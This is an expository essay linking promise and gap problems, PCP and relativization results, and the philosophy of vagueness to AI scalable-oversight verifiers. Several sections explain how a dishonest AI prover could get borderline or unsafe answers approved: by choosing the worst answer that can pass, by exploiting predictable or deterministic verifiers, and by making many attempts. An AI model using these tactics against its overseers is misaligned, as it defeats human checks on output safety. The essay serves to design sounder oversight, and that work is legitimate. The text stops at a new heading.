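# Promise problems and gap guarantees for vague properties such as safety and helpfulness

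## Promise problems, gap problems and proofs

In computational complexity theory, the study of how much time and memory problems require, a promise problem is a yes-or-no problem in which only some inputs have a required answer. An algorithm for it must answer yes for every input that clearly has the property and no for every input that clearly lacks it. Either answer is acceptable for any other input. The idea came from work on cryptography in the early 1980s, and complexity theorists now use it largely to study approximation.

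Safety and helpfulness might also be treated as promise problems. Some answers from an AI system are plainly safe, some are plainly dangerous, and many fall in between, where careful people disagree. A promise problem allows any verdict on the cases in between, so nobody has to draw a sharp line through them. This weakens the guarantee only a little if such cases arise rarely and by accident, but it may weaken it a great deal if a party that wants approval can search for them.

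### From decision problems to promise problems

An ordinary decision problem consists of one predicate P, such as "x is a prime number". An algorithm solves the problem if it halts on every instance x (every input that someone might submit for a verdict) and outputs "yes" exactly when P(x) holds. Even, Selman and Yacobi (1984), in *The Complexity of Promise Problems with Applications to Public-Key Cryptography*, replaced the single predicate with a pair (Q, R). The promise Q picks out the instances that matter, and the property R is the question about them. A machine M solves (Q, R) if, for every x:

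if Q(x) holds, then M halts on x, and M(x) = "yes" exactly when R(x) holds.

Where the promise Q fails, the definition imposes no condition. Clearly good instances satisfy both Q and R, clearly bad ones satisfy Q but not R, and all instances outside Q are borderline. The complexity theorist Oded Goldreich describes the same object as a three-way partition of all inputs. *On defining PPT-search problems* (Goldreich, 2024) calls a procedure's behavior outside the promise "immaterial". An ordinary decision problem is the special case in which Q holds for every input.

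Promise problems were first applied to code-breaking. In a public-key cryptosystem, the receiver runs a key generator on a secret random string, publishes the resulting encryption key and keeps the decryption key private. Anyone can use the public key to encrypt a message M as a cryptogram C. Cracking the system means recovering M from C and the public key alone. Even and colleagues recast this task as a yes-or-no problem. The input contains a public key, a cryptogram C and a trial message M′, read as a binary number. The promise is that the key came from the generator and that C is the encryption of some message M under that key. The property to be decided is M′ ≥ M. An attacker who can solve this problem can find M by binary search, halving the range of possible messages with each question, so a 1,000-bit message takes about 1,000 questions.

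Outside the promise the question makes no sense, because there may be no M to compare with M′. An attacker can ignore such inputs, because real traffic consists of genuine keys and genuine cryptograms. An algorithm that reads all of that traffic has broken the system, even if it returns what the 1984 paper calls "garbage" on malformed input. If a designer instead measured security by the ordinary decision problem "Q and R both hold", that problem might be hard only because genuine keys are hard to recognize. The designer would then vouch for a system whose messages anyone could read. The designer could not make the opposite mistake of rejecting a secure system, because any algorithm for the combined problem also solves the promise problem.

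In this example, honest users choose the instances, and they gain nothing by sending an eavesdropper malformed cryptograms. The case that Even and colleagues make for ignoring the borderline region relies on this, though they do not put it in these terms.

### What counts as a solution

A promise problem usually has many solutions, where a solution is a complete classification of all instances that is right on the clear ones. Even and colleagues characterize them exactly. A set A of accepted instances is a solution if and only if

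A = (Q ∩ R) ∪ B, for some set B disjoint from Q.

(They also require that a computer can decide membership in A and B.) In words, A must contain every clearly good instance and no clearly bad one, and it may contain any of the borderline instances.

Suppose there are six instances, of which a and b are clearly good, c and d are borderline, and e and f are clearly bad. Then Q = {a, b, e, f}. The predicate R also has a truth value on c and d, so let R = {a, b, c}. A solution must agree with R on Q but can accept any subset of {c, d}, so the problem has four solutions.

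| Borderline instances accepted (B) | Solution (A) | Remark |
|---|---|---|
| none | a, b | the smallest solution, Q ∩ R |
| c | a, b, c | R itself |
| d | a, b, d | accepts d and rejects c |
| c and d | a, b, c, d | the largest solution, everything except e and f |

With k borderline instances there are 2^k solutions, and R is one of them, with no special standing. The definition doesn't rank instances, so {a, b, d} is a solution even if everyone agrees that c is better than d. Someone who knows only that an algorithm solves the promise problem knows that it implements one of these four sets, but not which one.

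The freedom disappears if the promise is easy to check. Even and colleagues prove that when a fast algorithm can test Q, any solution A yields the smallest solution, because one can accept x only if it passes the test and belongs to A. A verifier with such a test could reject every borderline instance. For encryption keys, a fast test may not exist, because confirming that a key came from the generator can require finding the secret string used to generate it. Vague properties also have no obvious test for borderline cases.

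Sometimes an algorithm can safely use an unreliable subroutine even without a test. The example in the 1984 paper involves logical formulas, which are satisfiable if some assignment of true and false to their variables makes them true. The promise is that exactly one of two formulas is satisfiable, and the question is whether it is the first. Even and colleagues show that any solution to this problem, whatever it answers when the promise fails, is enough to decide whether an arbitrary formula is satisfiable. The algorithm makes two copies of the formula, one with the first variable set to false and one with it set to true, and uses the solution to choose between them. It then repeats this on the chosen copy with the next variable.

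If exactly one copy is satisfiable, the promise holds and the answer is correct. If both are, the promise fails, but either choice preserves satisfiability. If neither is, the original formula was unsatisfiable, and evaluating it once every variable has a value will show this. The procedure routinely makes queries outside the promise, but it is designed so that bad answers to them can't make the final result wrong. A protocol for judging AI outputs would need a similar reason why wrong or arbitrary answers do no harm.

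### Gap problems

Goldreich's 2005 *On Promise Problems (a survey in memory of Shimon Even)* reviews two decades of uses for promise problems. Among them are "gap problems", which express approximation as a promise problem. In a gap problem, each instance has a score, and the borderline region is an interval of scores.

The standard example again uses formulas, now written as lists of clauses, which are small conditions such as "x is true, or y is false, or z is true". The score of a formula is the largest fraction of its clauses that a single assignment can satisfy. For a threshold ρ below 1, an algorithm for the gap problem must accept formulas with score 1 and reject formulas with score at most ρ, and may do anything with the rest. The gap is 1 − ρ.

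When ρ = 0.9, a formula with 1,000 clauses is clearly good if some assignment satisfies all of them and clearly bad if no assignment satisfies more than 900. A formula whose best assignment satisfies 999 is borderline in the gap problem, although an ordinary satisfiability algorithm must reject it because it is unsatisfiable. Anyone who can estimate scores to within 0.04 can solve this gap problem by accepting whenever the estimate exceeds 0.95. So if the gap problem is hard, estimating scores that closely must also be hard. Theorists care about the gap problem mainly because it lets them prove hardness of approximation in this way.

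The gap can't be arbitrarily wide. If every clause contains three different variables, a random assignment satisfies each clause with probability 7/8, so every such formula has a score of at least 7/8. If ρ were below 7/8, there would be no clearly bad instances. Other gap problems use an instance's distance from having a property as its score, and an auditor can use that version.

### Provers, verifiers and repetition

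In an interactive proof, a verifier gets help from a much more powerful prover in deciding whether to accept an instance. The prover wants the verifier to accept and may be dishonest. The verifier exchanges messages with the prover, makes some random choices, and then accepts or rejects. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) applies this scheme to AI training, with an AI model as the prover and a human as the verifier.

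Completeness and soundness measure how good the proof is. The proof has completeness c if an honest prover can get the verifier to accept every clearly good instance with probability at least c. It has soundness s if no prover can get the verifier to accept a clearly bad instance with probability above s. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) defines a version for two competing provers and requires 1 ≥ c > 1/2 > s ≥ 0. That definition treats every instance as either good or bad. Extending it to a promise problem means imposing the two conditions on the clear instances only, so the verifier may accept a borderline instance with any probability from 0 to 1.

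Repeating the protocol makes errors less likely. Suppose an honest prover always succeeds and a dishonest one succeeds on a clearly bad instance at most half the time. The verifier runs the protocol k times with fresh random choices and accepts only if the prover succeeds in every run. The honest prover still always succeeds, but the dishonest one succeeds with probability at most 2^−k, which is below one in a thousand at k = 10.

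If honest provers sometimes fail too, the verifier can take the majority outcome, as Brown-Cohen and colleagues note. More generally, it can accept when the share of accepting runs exceeds the midpoint between c and s. Hoeffding's inequality then bounds the probability of error on a clear instance after k runs by exp(−k(c − s)²/2). With c = 2/3 and s = 1/3, 100 runs bring this bound below 0.4 percent. If c and s are only 0.01 apart, reaching the same bound takes more than 100,000 runs.

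Repeating the verification does not help with borderline instances, and it can make them more useful to a dishonest prover. If the verifier accepts a borderline instance with probability 0.6 in a single run, a majority vote over 1,000 runs will almost certainly accept it. Soundness does not rule this out, because it applies only to clearly bad instances. Repetition makes the verdict predictable, which helps a prover looking for instances that the verifier treats leniently.

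Goldreich identifies another limit for algorithms that must find a good solution instead of judging a given one. Each candidate solution is valid, invalid or "in limbo". If the algorithm finds a valid solution two times in three, many runs will almost surely produce one. But suppose the available test usually passes valid solutions and fails invalid ones, and behaves arbitrarily on those in limbo. It cannot single out a valid solution, because limbo solutions may pass too. Goldreich prefers to replace the three classes with a quality score between 0 and 1 that a fast algorithm can estimate, and to ask only for a solution close to the best available. Repeated runs then help, because one can keep the candidate with the highest estimate.

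### How the PCP theorem creates a gap

So far, the prover has not chosen the instance. A dishonest prover who can choose it does best with a formula that is barely unsatisfiable. Suppose the prover claims that a formula of 1,000 clauses is satisfiable, when the best assignment satisfies only 999 of them, and sends that assignment. A verifier who checks one random clause catches the false claim with probability 1/1,000, and needs nearly 700 random checks for an even chance of catching it.

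The PCP (probabilistically checkable proof) theorem, which Sanjeev Arora and several colleagues proved in 1992, removes this advantage. It concerns NP, the class of problems in which every "yes" answer has a reasonably short certificate that a computer can check quickly. Satisfiability is the classic example, with a satisfying assignment as the certificate. For every problem in NP, certificates can be written so that a verifier reads only a constant number of bits and makes a number of coin tosses proportional to log n, where n is the length of the claim. If the claim is true, some certificate passes with probability 1. If the claim is false, every string offered as a certificate passes with probability at most 1/2.

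A gap problem follows in a few steps:

1. Because the verifier tosses so few coins, there are only polynomially many possible outcomes, and one can list them all.
2. Each outcome fixes which q bits of the certificate the verifier reads and which patterns of those bits it rejects.
3. Treat each bit of the certificate as a true-or-false variable, and for each rejected pattern write one clause that rules it out. Each outcome contributes at most 2^q clauses.
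4. If the claim is true, the good certificate satisfies every clause. If it is false, every assignment fails at least half of the checks, and so violates at least one clause in every 2·2^q.

Since q is a constant, the last fraction doesn't depend on the claim's length. (Reducing the clauses to three variables each shrinks the fraction by another constant factor.) The new formula is either fully satisfiable or far from it. The original formula, in which only 999 of the 1,000 clauses can be satisfied at once, becomes one in which a fixed share of the clauses must fail, so a handful of random checks will probably find a failure.

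Borderline formulas still exist, but this procedure never produces one. The verifier does the re-encoding by a fixed public rule, so the prover controls only the assignment. Even if a dishonest prover starts from the false claim that is hardest to detect, the new formula will be a clearly bad instance. The promise therefore holds by construction and doesn't depend on trusting the prover.

### Why the method fails for human judgment

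The re-encoding needs an explicit description of the computation behind the claim, which claims about the quality of AI outputs rarely have. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a language model that drafts a legal contract. Whether each passage is correct depends on how people would read it, and paying experts to read the whole contract would be far too expensive for a single training label. They therefore model human judgment as an oracle, a black box that answers each question with one bit and whose workings neither prover nor verifier can inspect. Each of the verifier's queries to this oracle stands for a question to a real rater, so the verifier should make as few as possible. They also allow for noisy judgment, in which each reply is an independent random bit. Repeating queries can average out this noise, but not a bias that all the raters share.

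A theorem "relativizes" if it remains true no matter which black box the computations can consult. The PCP theorem does not relativize, and neither does IP = PSPACE, the theorem that a single prover can convince a fast verifier of the result of any computation that uses a reasonable amount of memory. Brown-Cohen and colleagues state flatly that both become false once computations have access to a black box.

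*The Role of Relativization in Complexity Theory* (Fortnow, 1994) proves that the PCP theorem fails relative to some oracle. The proof hides a single string in the oracle, which can be thought of as a list that a verifier can query to check whether a given string is on it. The claim to be verified is that the list contains some string of length n^(2k). The string itself is an easy certificate, so the problem belongs to NP with the oracle. Consider any verifier that runs in time n^i and reads at most n^k bits of the certificate. For fixed coin tosses, those bits can take at most 2^(n^k) values, so across all possible certificates the verifier can query at most n^i · 2^(n^k) different strings, out of 2^(n^(2k)) candidates. With n = 10, k = 1 and i = 3, it can query about a million strings out of more than 10^30.

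It follows that for large n there is some string x that the verifier has less than a 1/4 chance of asking about, whatever the certificate. If the list contains only x, the claim is true, and some certificate must pass with probability 1. If x is then removed, the claim becomes false, and no certificate should pass with probability above 1/2. But the same certificate still passes with probability at least 3/4, because the verifier asks about x less than a quarter of the time. The two cases differ in a single answer of the black box, and no re-encoding has spread that difference widely enough for a few random checks to find it.

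Fortnow designed that oracle to defeat the theorem, and human judgment was not designed that way, but later results show the same failure for black boxes that nobody built for that purpose. Chiesa and Liu (2020), in *On the Impossibility of Probabilistic Proofs in Relativized Worlds*, prove several impossibility theorems for natural oracles. Barbara, Chiesa and Guan (2024), in *Relativized Succinct Arguments in the ROM Do Not Exist*, prove that for some t-step computations that query an oracle returning random answers, no proof system lets the verifier make substantially fewer than t queries, the number needed to run the computation. This remains true with extra rounds of interaction, and when dishonest provers are assumed to have limited computing power. Chen and colleagues explain that if the output depends on every one of the oracle's answers, the verifier has to check them all.

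The way the oracle is consulted affects where the argument fails. In *On the Relativization of Probabilistically Checkable Proofs*, Jutla, Patthak and Rudra show that the gap-amplification step in the proof of the PCP theorem holds under one access rule and fails under another, and that the theorem itself holds under one version of a stronger rule. Consulting human raters seems closest to the ordinary rule, which requires writing out the whole question before getting an answer, and Fortnow's theorem applies under that rule.

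These theorems rule out any method that works for every black box, but human judgment might still be efficiently checkable, since people's verdicts have structure that a random function lacks. However, known PCP constructions need a specific kind of structure. Fortnow attributes their failure on arbitrary black boxes to their use of algebra, and Chen and colleagues construct an efficient single-prover protocol for oracles that a low-degree polynomial describes. Nobody can give a verifier such a polynomial for a rater's opinion of a contract. Guan, Kalai and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding*, add that nobody knows what abilities future AI systems will have, which is a reason to want guarantees that hold for any oracle. They and Chen and colleagues avoid the impossibility by restricting which computations they cover, while Brown-Cohen and colleagues add a second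 prover.

The PCP theorem's protection against borderline instances is not available in general when the verdict rests on human judgment. None of these theorems states this, but it follows from them for vague properties. A verifier who depends on raters has no general procedure for turning a doubtful answer into a clearly good or clearly bad one before judging it, and so has to deal with whatever instance the prover submits.

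## A series of answers from clearly safe to clearly unsafe

Suppose a parent asks an AI system how to treat a child's fever, and there are 101 possible answers, ordered from best to worst. The best gives the right dose of paracetamol for the child's weight, lists the warning signs and explains when to call a doctor. Each later answer is slightly worse than the one before, because the dose is a few milligrams higher or a warning is a little vaguer. The last recommends a dangerous overdose. Their invented safety scores fall from 1.00 to 0.00 in steps of 0.01. The 21 answers that score 0.80 or more are clearly good, the 31 that score 0.30 or less are clearly bad, and the other 49 are borderline.

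### The sorites paradox

No doctor could defend the view that the answer scoring 0.57 is safe and the answer scoring 0.56 is not. The difference is too small to matter, and the same seems true of every other pair of neighboring answers. But if a step of 0.01 never turns a safe answer into an unsafe one, then 100 such steps don't either, so the overdose would be safe too.

This is a version of the sorites paradox, named after the Greek word for a heap. One grain of wheat is not a heap, and adding a single grain never seems to make one, so a million grains would not be a heap either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* (1997) credits the puzzle to Eubulides, a philosopher of the fourth century BC, and lists three conditions for it. The cases must be ordered on a scale that determines whether the word applies, neighboring cases must differ only slightly, and the word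 must be true of the first case and false of the last. The fever answers meet all three conditions.

Philosophers call the troublesome premise "tolerance". *From Real Analysis to the Sorites Paradox via Reverse Mathematics* (Dean and Sanders, 2025) states it for a line of men, each a millimeter taller than the one before. If adding a millimeter never turns a short man into one who is not short, and the first man, at 1.2 meters, is short, then a man of 2.2 meters is also short. For the fever answers, the premise is that if answer x is safe, and the scores of x and y differ by at most 0.01, then answer y is also safe.

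Rejecting tolerance seems no better. If the first answer is safe and the last is not, somewhere in the series a safe answer comes immediately before an unsafe one. Competent speakers apparently have to draw a line, but no place for it looks defensible.

In a promise problem, any program that gives a verdict on every answer, accepts the one at 0.80 and rejects the one at 0.30 must still switch from accepting to rejecting somewhere in between. The problem doesn't determine where, so nobody has to claim that safety ends where a particular program switches. The last answer that a verifier must accept and the first that it must reject are 50 steps apart, so no two neighbors have opposite required verdicts.

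Wright (2010), in *The Illusion of Higher-Order Vagueness*, compares two ways of stating that a word has no sharp boundary. If x′ is the answer just after x, they come to this:

(1) There is no x such that x is safe and x′ is not safe.

(2) There is no x such that x is definitely safe and x′ is definitely not safe.

Statement (1) produces the paradox. The overdose is not safe, so by (1) the answer before it is not safe, and so on back to the best answer. Statement (2) rules out only a direct jump from definite safety to definite danger, and does not lead to a contradiction on its own. If "definitely safe" means clearly good and "definitely not safe" means clearly bad, the example satisfies (2), because 49 answers lie between the two.

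*Concepts Without Boundaries* (Sainsbury, 1990) explains why we can draw a line even when a word is vague. A shop may put its tubes of paint on a shelf marked "red" and a shelf marked "yellow", even if the yellowest red and the reddest yellow look almost the same. The meaning of "red" allows the shop to divide the tubes there but doesn't require it to. On this view, sorites reasoning wrongly assumes that if nobody has to draw a line at some point, nobody may. A verifier for a promise problem may likewise draw a line between two borderline answers that are almost the same.

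### Solutions and sharpenings

*Vagueness, Truth and Logic* (Fine, 1975) defines an artificial word that is in effect a promise problem. A number is "nice" if it is greater than 15 and not nice if it is less than 13, which leaves 13, 14 and 15 open. Fine regards vagueness in general as a deficiency of meaning of this kind, which speakers could remove in various ways by making the word more precise. An admissible sharpening (Fine's "complete and admissible specification") settles every case and respects what the word already means. Under this theory, known as supervaluationism, a vague sentence is true if it is true under every admissible sharpening, false if it is false under every one, and otherwise neither.

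The solutions to a promise problem are the complete classifications that are right on all the clear instances. They behave much like Fine's sharpenings, though Fine was not writing about computation. Every solution classifies clearly good answers as good and clearly bad answers as bad, but some solutions classify a borderline answer as good and others classify it as bad.

The two ideas also deal with the sorites in a similar way. Under every sharpening of "safe", some safe answer comes immediately before an unsafe one, so Fine counts the tolerance premise as false. The place differs between sharpenings, so no particular answer is the last safe one under all of them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that critics find it strange that "there is a last safe answer" can be true when "this is the last safe answer" isn't true of any particular answer. For promise problems this isn't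 strange, because the claim is about many different programs, which each have a switching point but don't all share the same one. Someone who builds a verifier still has to pick one of these programs, and with it an arbitrary line.

### When the worse answer passes

The parallel fails when we compare two borderline answers. A solution may accept the answer scoring 0.40 and reject the one scoring 0.70. Each verdict is allowed because both answers are borderline, but a doctor who saw both verdicts together would conclude that the verifier had made a mistake.

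Fine points out that borderline cases can be logically related to each other, and calls these relations penumbral connections. For example, if one man counts as bald, so does a man with fewer hairs, even if both are borderline. Every admissible sharpening has to respect these connections, whereas a solution to a promise problem only has to be right on the clear cases.

One can repair this by adding a monotonicity requirement:

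if the verifier accepts x, and y scores at least as high as x, then the verifier accepts y.

Dean and Sanders state Fine's connection in the same form for height: if a is short and b is shorter than a, then b is short. The corresponding rule for a randomized verifier is that the probability of acceptance never falls as the score rises.

Requiring the verdicts to be monotone rules out almost all the solutions. With 49 borderline answers there are 2^49 solutions, or about 560 trillion, and only 50 of them are monotone, one for each place where the verdict can switch. A promise problem doesn't impose this requirement, because it specifies the permissible verdicts for each instance separately and allows every combination of them. A designer has to add monotonicity as a separate condition.

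Monotonicity makes a verifier much easier to examine. An auditor who doesn't know how a verifier treats the 49 borderline answers would ordinarily have to try all of them. If the verifier is monotone and makes no random choices, one rejection at 0.55 shows that it also rejects everything below 0.55, so an auditor or a dishonest prover needs only six well-chosen questions to find the point where it switches from rejecting to accepting.

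To apply monotonicity, we must be able to say which of two answers is better. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that two reddish patches may differ in hue, brightness and saturation without either being redder. Similarly, one answer about a fever may give too high a dose while another leaves out a warning sign, and doctors may be unable to rank them. Monotonicity then applies only to the pairs they can rank, so it excludes fewer solutions.

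Some penumbral connections link different words, and monotonicity does not cover these. In Fine's example, a blob of color on the border between pink and red may be borderline for both words, but "the blob is pink and red" is false. Suppose one verifier decides whether answers are safe and another decides whether they are harmful. Together they may classify the answer scoring 0.50 as both safe and harmful, even though each solves its own promise problem. Supervaluationism rules this out because, as Bennett and Gomez Alvarez (2023) put it in *Vagueness in Predicates and Objects*, each admissible sharpening makes the whole vocabulary precise in a coherent way. A designer can get the same effect by using one verifier for both questions and reading "harmful" as "not safe".

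### Clear cases without a clear edge

The example replaces one sharp line with two. A verifier must accept the answer at 0.80 but may accept or reject the one at 0.79. A doctor would find it as hard to explain why clear safety ends there as why safety ends at 0.56. The premise "If an answer is clearly safe, so is one that is 0.01 worse" looks as plausible as the original and leads to the same absurd conclusion. The border between the clear cases and the borderline cases seems to be vague too, a problem philosophers call higher-order vagueness.

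Sainsbury presses the objection with the word "child". A single heartbeat can't make someone stop being a child, or even stop being definitely a child. Sainsbury then defines an artificial word, "child*", which is true of people whose hearts have beaten less than a million times, false of people whose hearts have beaten more than a million and fifty times, and borderline for everyone else. Unlike the borderline cases of "child", those of "child*" begin and end abruptly. Sainsbury concludes that a concept is vague because it has no boundaries at all, even around its clear cases, and not because it has borderline cases. By this standard, a promise problem models "child*" rather than "child".

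An obvious response is to add more gaps. Between the clearly safe answers and the borderline ones, one could put a group of answers for which it is unclear whether they are clearly safe. Wright (1992), in *Is Higher Order Vagueness Coherent*, argues that this response is unstable. The 2010 paper restates the argument, which relies on a rule that whatever follows from definite truths is itself a definite truth. Applied to the fever answers, it runs as follows:

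1. Suppose that no answer that is definitely clearly safe comes immediately before one that is definitely not clearly safe, and that this is itself a definite truth. This is the new gap.
2. Suppose that the answer at 0.50 is definitely not clearly safe.
3. If the answer at 0.51 were clearly safe, the rule would make it definitely clearly safe. It would then come immediately before the answer at 0.50, which step 1 rules out. So it is not clearly safe.
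4. Step 3 used only definite truths, so by the rule the answer at 0.51 is definitely not clearly safe.
5. Repeating steps 3 and 4 another 49 times shows that the best answer of all, at 1.00, is not clearly safe.

Giving up the rule blocks the argument. "Definitely definitely safe" is then a stronger claim than "definitely safe", and each new edge needs its own buffer of unclear cases, without end. But Wright notes Delia Fara's objection that a finite series has too few items for infinitely many separate buffers, so some borderline cases would have to belong to infinitely many levels at once.

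Wright concludes that the endless hierarchy is an illusion that comes from treating borderline cases as a third kind of thing between the safe and the unsafe. This conclusion removes the hierarchy but does not give the clear cases a sharp boundary. Wright agrees that a new word for the middle cases would not make ordinary language precise.

### The view that there is a hidden line

Some philosophers think there is a sharp line somewhere in the series. According to their view, called epistemicism, vague words have sharp boundaries, and vagueness is only our ignorance of where they are. Wright (1995), in *The Epistemic Conception of Vagueness*, describes the view as denying any real indeterminacy between the bald and the non-bald or the small and the large. Williamson (1996), in *Wright on the epistemic conception of vagueness*, defends the view that statements about borderline cases are true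 or false, but we cannot know which.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Williamson explains this ignorance by arguing that the way people use a word fixes its boundary, and that nobody can know the whole pattern of use or exactly how it determines the boundary. Knowledge of vague matters therefore needs a margin for error. A doctor can know that an answer is safe only if slightly worse answers are safe too, since otherwise the verdict would be right only by luck. If the hidden boundary is at 0.55 and the margin is 0.05, doctors can recognize safety only from about 0.60 upward. This gives epistemicists their own reason to want a gap, since one shouldn't require a verdict that nobody could reliably get right.

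Many philosophers doubt that usage picks out such an exact boundary. On either view nobody can say where the line is, so the dispute matters less for the design of a verifier than it might seem, but it does affect what it means to accept a borderline answer. For Fine, the answer at 0.50 is neither safe nor unsafe, and calling it safe is one permissible way of settling an open question. If Williamson is right and the line is at 0.55, the answer is unsafe and a verifier that accepts it has made a mistake, although nobody could prove it. "The verifier may answer anything" then means only that nobody will hold the verifier responsible for the mistake, and a prover who submits borderline answers may be getting unsafe ones approved.

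### Choosing precise thresholds well inside the clear cases

The designer of a verifier can reply to the higher-order objection by choosing sharp thresholds without claiming that they come from the meaning of "safe". Sainsbury explicitly allows people to stipulate a sharp boundary by convention, even though the concept has none. Fine describes a similar policy of treating anything with a hint of being borderline as a clear borderline case.

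In the example, a designer might move the upper threshold from 0.80 to 0.90 and the lower one from 0.30 to 0.15. Doctors may argue about whether the answer at 0.80 is clearly safe, but they would have much less to argue about at 0.90. Moving the thresholds this way works mathematically, because a promise problem needs two precise sets that don't overlap, and those sets don't have to contain all the clear cases.

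However, the guarantee is weaker because the gap grows from 0.50 to 0.75. Only 11 answers are now clearly good and 16 clearly bad, which leaves 74 borderline, up from 49. An answer scoring 0.20, which a verifier previously had to reject, may now pass. Any verifier that solved the old problem also solves the new one, so its behavior need not get worse.

Precise thresholds are of little use without precise scores. Marra (2013), in *The Problem of Artificial Precision in Theories of Vagueness*, discusses this problem for theories that use degrees of truth between 0 and 1. One can ask what would make a coat red to degree 0.322 rather than 0.321, and likewise what would make an answer's safety score exactly 0.30. If two reasonable scoring methods give an answer 0.28 and 0.33, it is unclear whether the verifier has to reject it.

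Two approaches avoid this problem. One is to define the score by a procedure, such as the share of a large panel of doctors who would call the answer safe. The score is then exact, but it measures the panel's opinion, and even a unanimous panel can be wrong. The other is to require rejection only if every reasonable way of scoring puts the answer at 0.30 or below, which widens the gap again.

A verifier can judge all the clear cases correctly even when it's unclear exactly where they end. Suppose it estimates scores to within 0.10 and accepts an answer whenever its estimate is above 0.55. It will accept every answer that scores above 0.65 and reject every answer that scores below 0.45. Its verdicts on the clear cases will therefore be right as long as all clearly safe answers score above 0.65 and all clearly unsafe ones score below 0.45. Higher-order vagueness makes the guarantee hard to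 state exactly, but a verifier can still satisfy it if the gap is wide enough.

### When the prover chooses the answer

None of this depends on where the answers come from. Now suppose a prover chooses which answer to submit and gains something whenever the verifier accepts. Soundness guarantees that the verifier accepts each clearly bad answer with probability at most s.

If s is 0, an accepted answer is not clearly bad, which in the example means its score is above 0.30. Nothing stronger follows, not even that the answer is probably good, because completeness concerns how often clearly good answers pass, not how many of the answers that pass are clearly good.

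How likely an accepted answer is to be good depends on what provers submit. Suppose an honest batch of 100 answers has 70 that are clearly good, 25 borderline and 5 clearly bad, and the verifier makes no errors on the clear ones. Even if it accepts every borderline answer, 70 of the 95 accepted answers, or about 74 percent, are clearly good. If an adversarial batch instead has 100 borderline answers, the same verifier accepts all of them, and none is clearly good. The verifier satisfies completeness and soundness perfectly in both cases, so its track record on the honest batch is of very little use in predicting how good the accepted answers from the adversarial batch will be.

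A prover who wants to do harm, or who finds poor answers easier to produce, will submit the worst answer that can pass. One solution to the promise problem accepts everything above 0.30, so the guarantee allows that answer to score as low as 0.31. If scores weren't limited to multiples of 0.01, the score could be arbitrarily close to 0.30. A particular verifier may well be stricter, but someone who knows only that it solves the promise problem can't count on that.

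Monotonicity rules out a verifier that rejects an answer at 0.70 but accepts one at 0.40. It doesn't change the worst case, because a verifier that accepts everything above 0.30 is monotone.

### Three rules for borderline answers

A designer worried about this could replace the free choice in the borderline region with a rule. "Must reject" requires the verifier to reject every borderline answer, and "must accept" requires it to accept every one. Among the solutions that Even and colleagues describe, "must reject" selects the smallest and "must accept" the largest. The following results are for a verifier that makes no errors where a verdict is required.

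| Rule for borderline answers | Honest batch: accepted | Honest batch: share of accepted answers that are clearly good | Adversarial batch: accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free | 70 to 95 | 74 to 100 percent | 0 to 100 |
| Must reject | 70 | 100 percent | 0 |
| Must accept | 95 | 74 percent | 100 |

Only "must reject" guarantees protection against the adversarial batch, but under it honest provers lose 25 answers that may have been useful. "Must accept" makes sense only where withholding a tolerable answer is the more serious mistake, and it makes a dishonest prover certain of acceptance. The free rule guarantees no more protection against an adversary than "must accept" does, although a particular verifier that follows it may do much better.

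The table leaves out how difficult the "must reject" rule is to follow, so the rule looks more attractive there than it should. The verifier must now accept the answer at 0.80 and reject the one at 0.79. These neighboring answers require opposite verdicts, so the rule brings back the hard line that the promise problem was supposed to avoid. The line is now at the edge of "clearly safe" instead of the edge of "safe", and higher-order vagueness suggests that it is no easier to find there.

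One can calculate the difficulty if the score is the share of doctors who would call an answer safe. The verifier asks randomly chosen doctors and accepts the answer if the share who say "safe" is above the midpoint between the two thresholds. Hoeffding's bound for k repeated runs also applies to k doctors, so with a gap of g between the thresholds, the verifier misjudges a clear answer with probability at most exp(−kg²/2). The next table shows how many doctors are enough to reduce this bound to 1 percent as the lower threshold rises and the upper threshold stays at 0.80.

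| Verifier must reject scores up to | Gap | Doctors asked per answer | Lowest score that the guarantee lets through |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.50 | 37 | 0.31 |
| 0.50 | 0.30 | 103 | 0.51 |
| 0.70 | 0.10 | 922 | 0.71 |
| 0.79 | 0.01 | 92,104 | 0.80 |

The requirement in the last row, "must reject", can be met only because the scores come in steps of 0.01. If they could take any value, there would be no gap, and no fixed number of randomly chosen doctors would be enough. "Must accept" has the same problem at the other end, since it requires the verifier to tell 0.31 from 0.30.

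The rows in between are more promising. Asking 922 doctors instead of 37 raises the worst score that the guarantee allows from 0.31 to 0.71. A dishonest prover will still aim for the bottom of the borderline region, but an answer there is now fairly good. The reply to the higher-order objection instead moved the lower threshold down to 0.15 so that nobody could dispute it. A designer who expects dishonest provers has a reason to move this threshold up, even though this means rejecting answers that nobody would call clearly bad.

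### Provers who try many times

Soundness limits the chance that a single clearly bad answer passes. A prover who can submit N clearly bad answers, or the same one N times, gets N chances. If the verifier makes fresh random choices each time and wrongly accepts with probability s, then the probability that at least one attempt succeeds is

1 − (1 − s)^N.

If the error rate s is 1 percent, a prover who makes 100 attempts has about a 63 percent chance of succeeding at least once. The chance is about the same for any large number of attempts N when s = 1/N, so an error rate of 1/N does not stop such a prover. With 100 attempts, the chance falls to about 10 percent at s = 0.001 and about 1 percent at s = 0.0001. In general, the chance of any success is at most N times s, so an s 100 times smaller than 1/N is enough to keep it below 1 percent.

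This is practical if repeating the check reduces the error. If each run at least halves the chance that a clearly bad answer passes, seven runs bring that chance below 1 percent for a single attempt. To keep the total chance within 1 percent when a prover has a million attempts, s must be at most one in 100 million, which takes 27 runs.

That calculation requires the error rate to hold for each clearly bad answer separately, with the randomness coming from the verifier. An average error rate over answers is a much weaker guarantee. Consider a program with no random choices that gives the wrong verdict on 100 out of 10,000 clearly bad answers. Its average error rate is 1 percent, but those 100 answers pass every time. A prover who tries answers at random will find one after about 100 attempts and can then reuse it. Rerunning the program doesn't help because it gives the same verdict.

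Soundness sets no limit on s for borderline answers. Suppose a verifier happens to accept a certain borderline answer only 5 percent of the time. A prover that makes 100 independent attempts has a more than 99 percent chance of getting it accepted at least once. A verifier that is unlikely to accept borderline answers therefore gives little protection unless it also limits the number of attempts, and the harm from accepted answers can add up.

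## A safety classifier with a middle label

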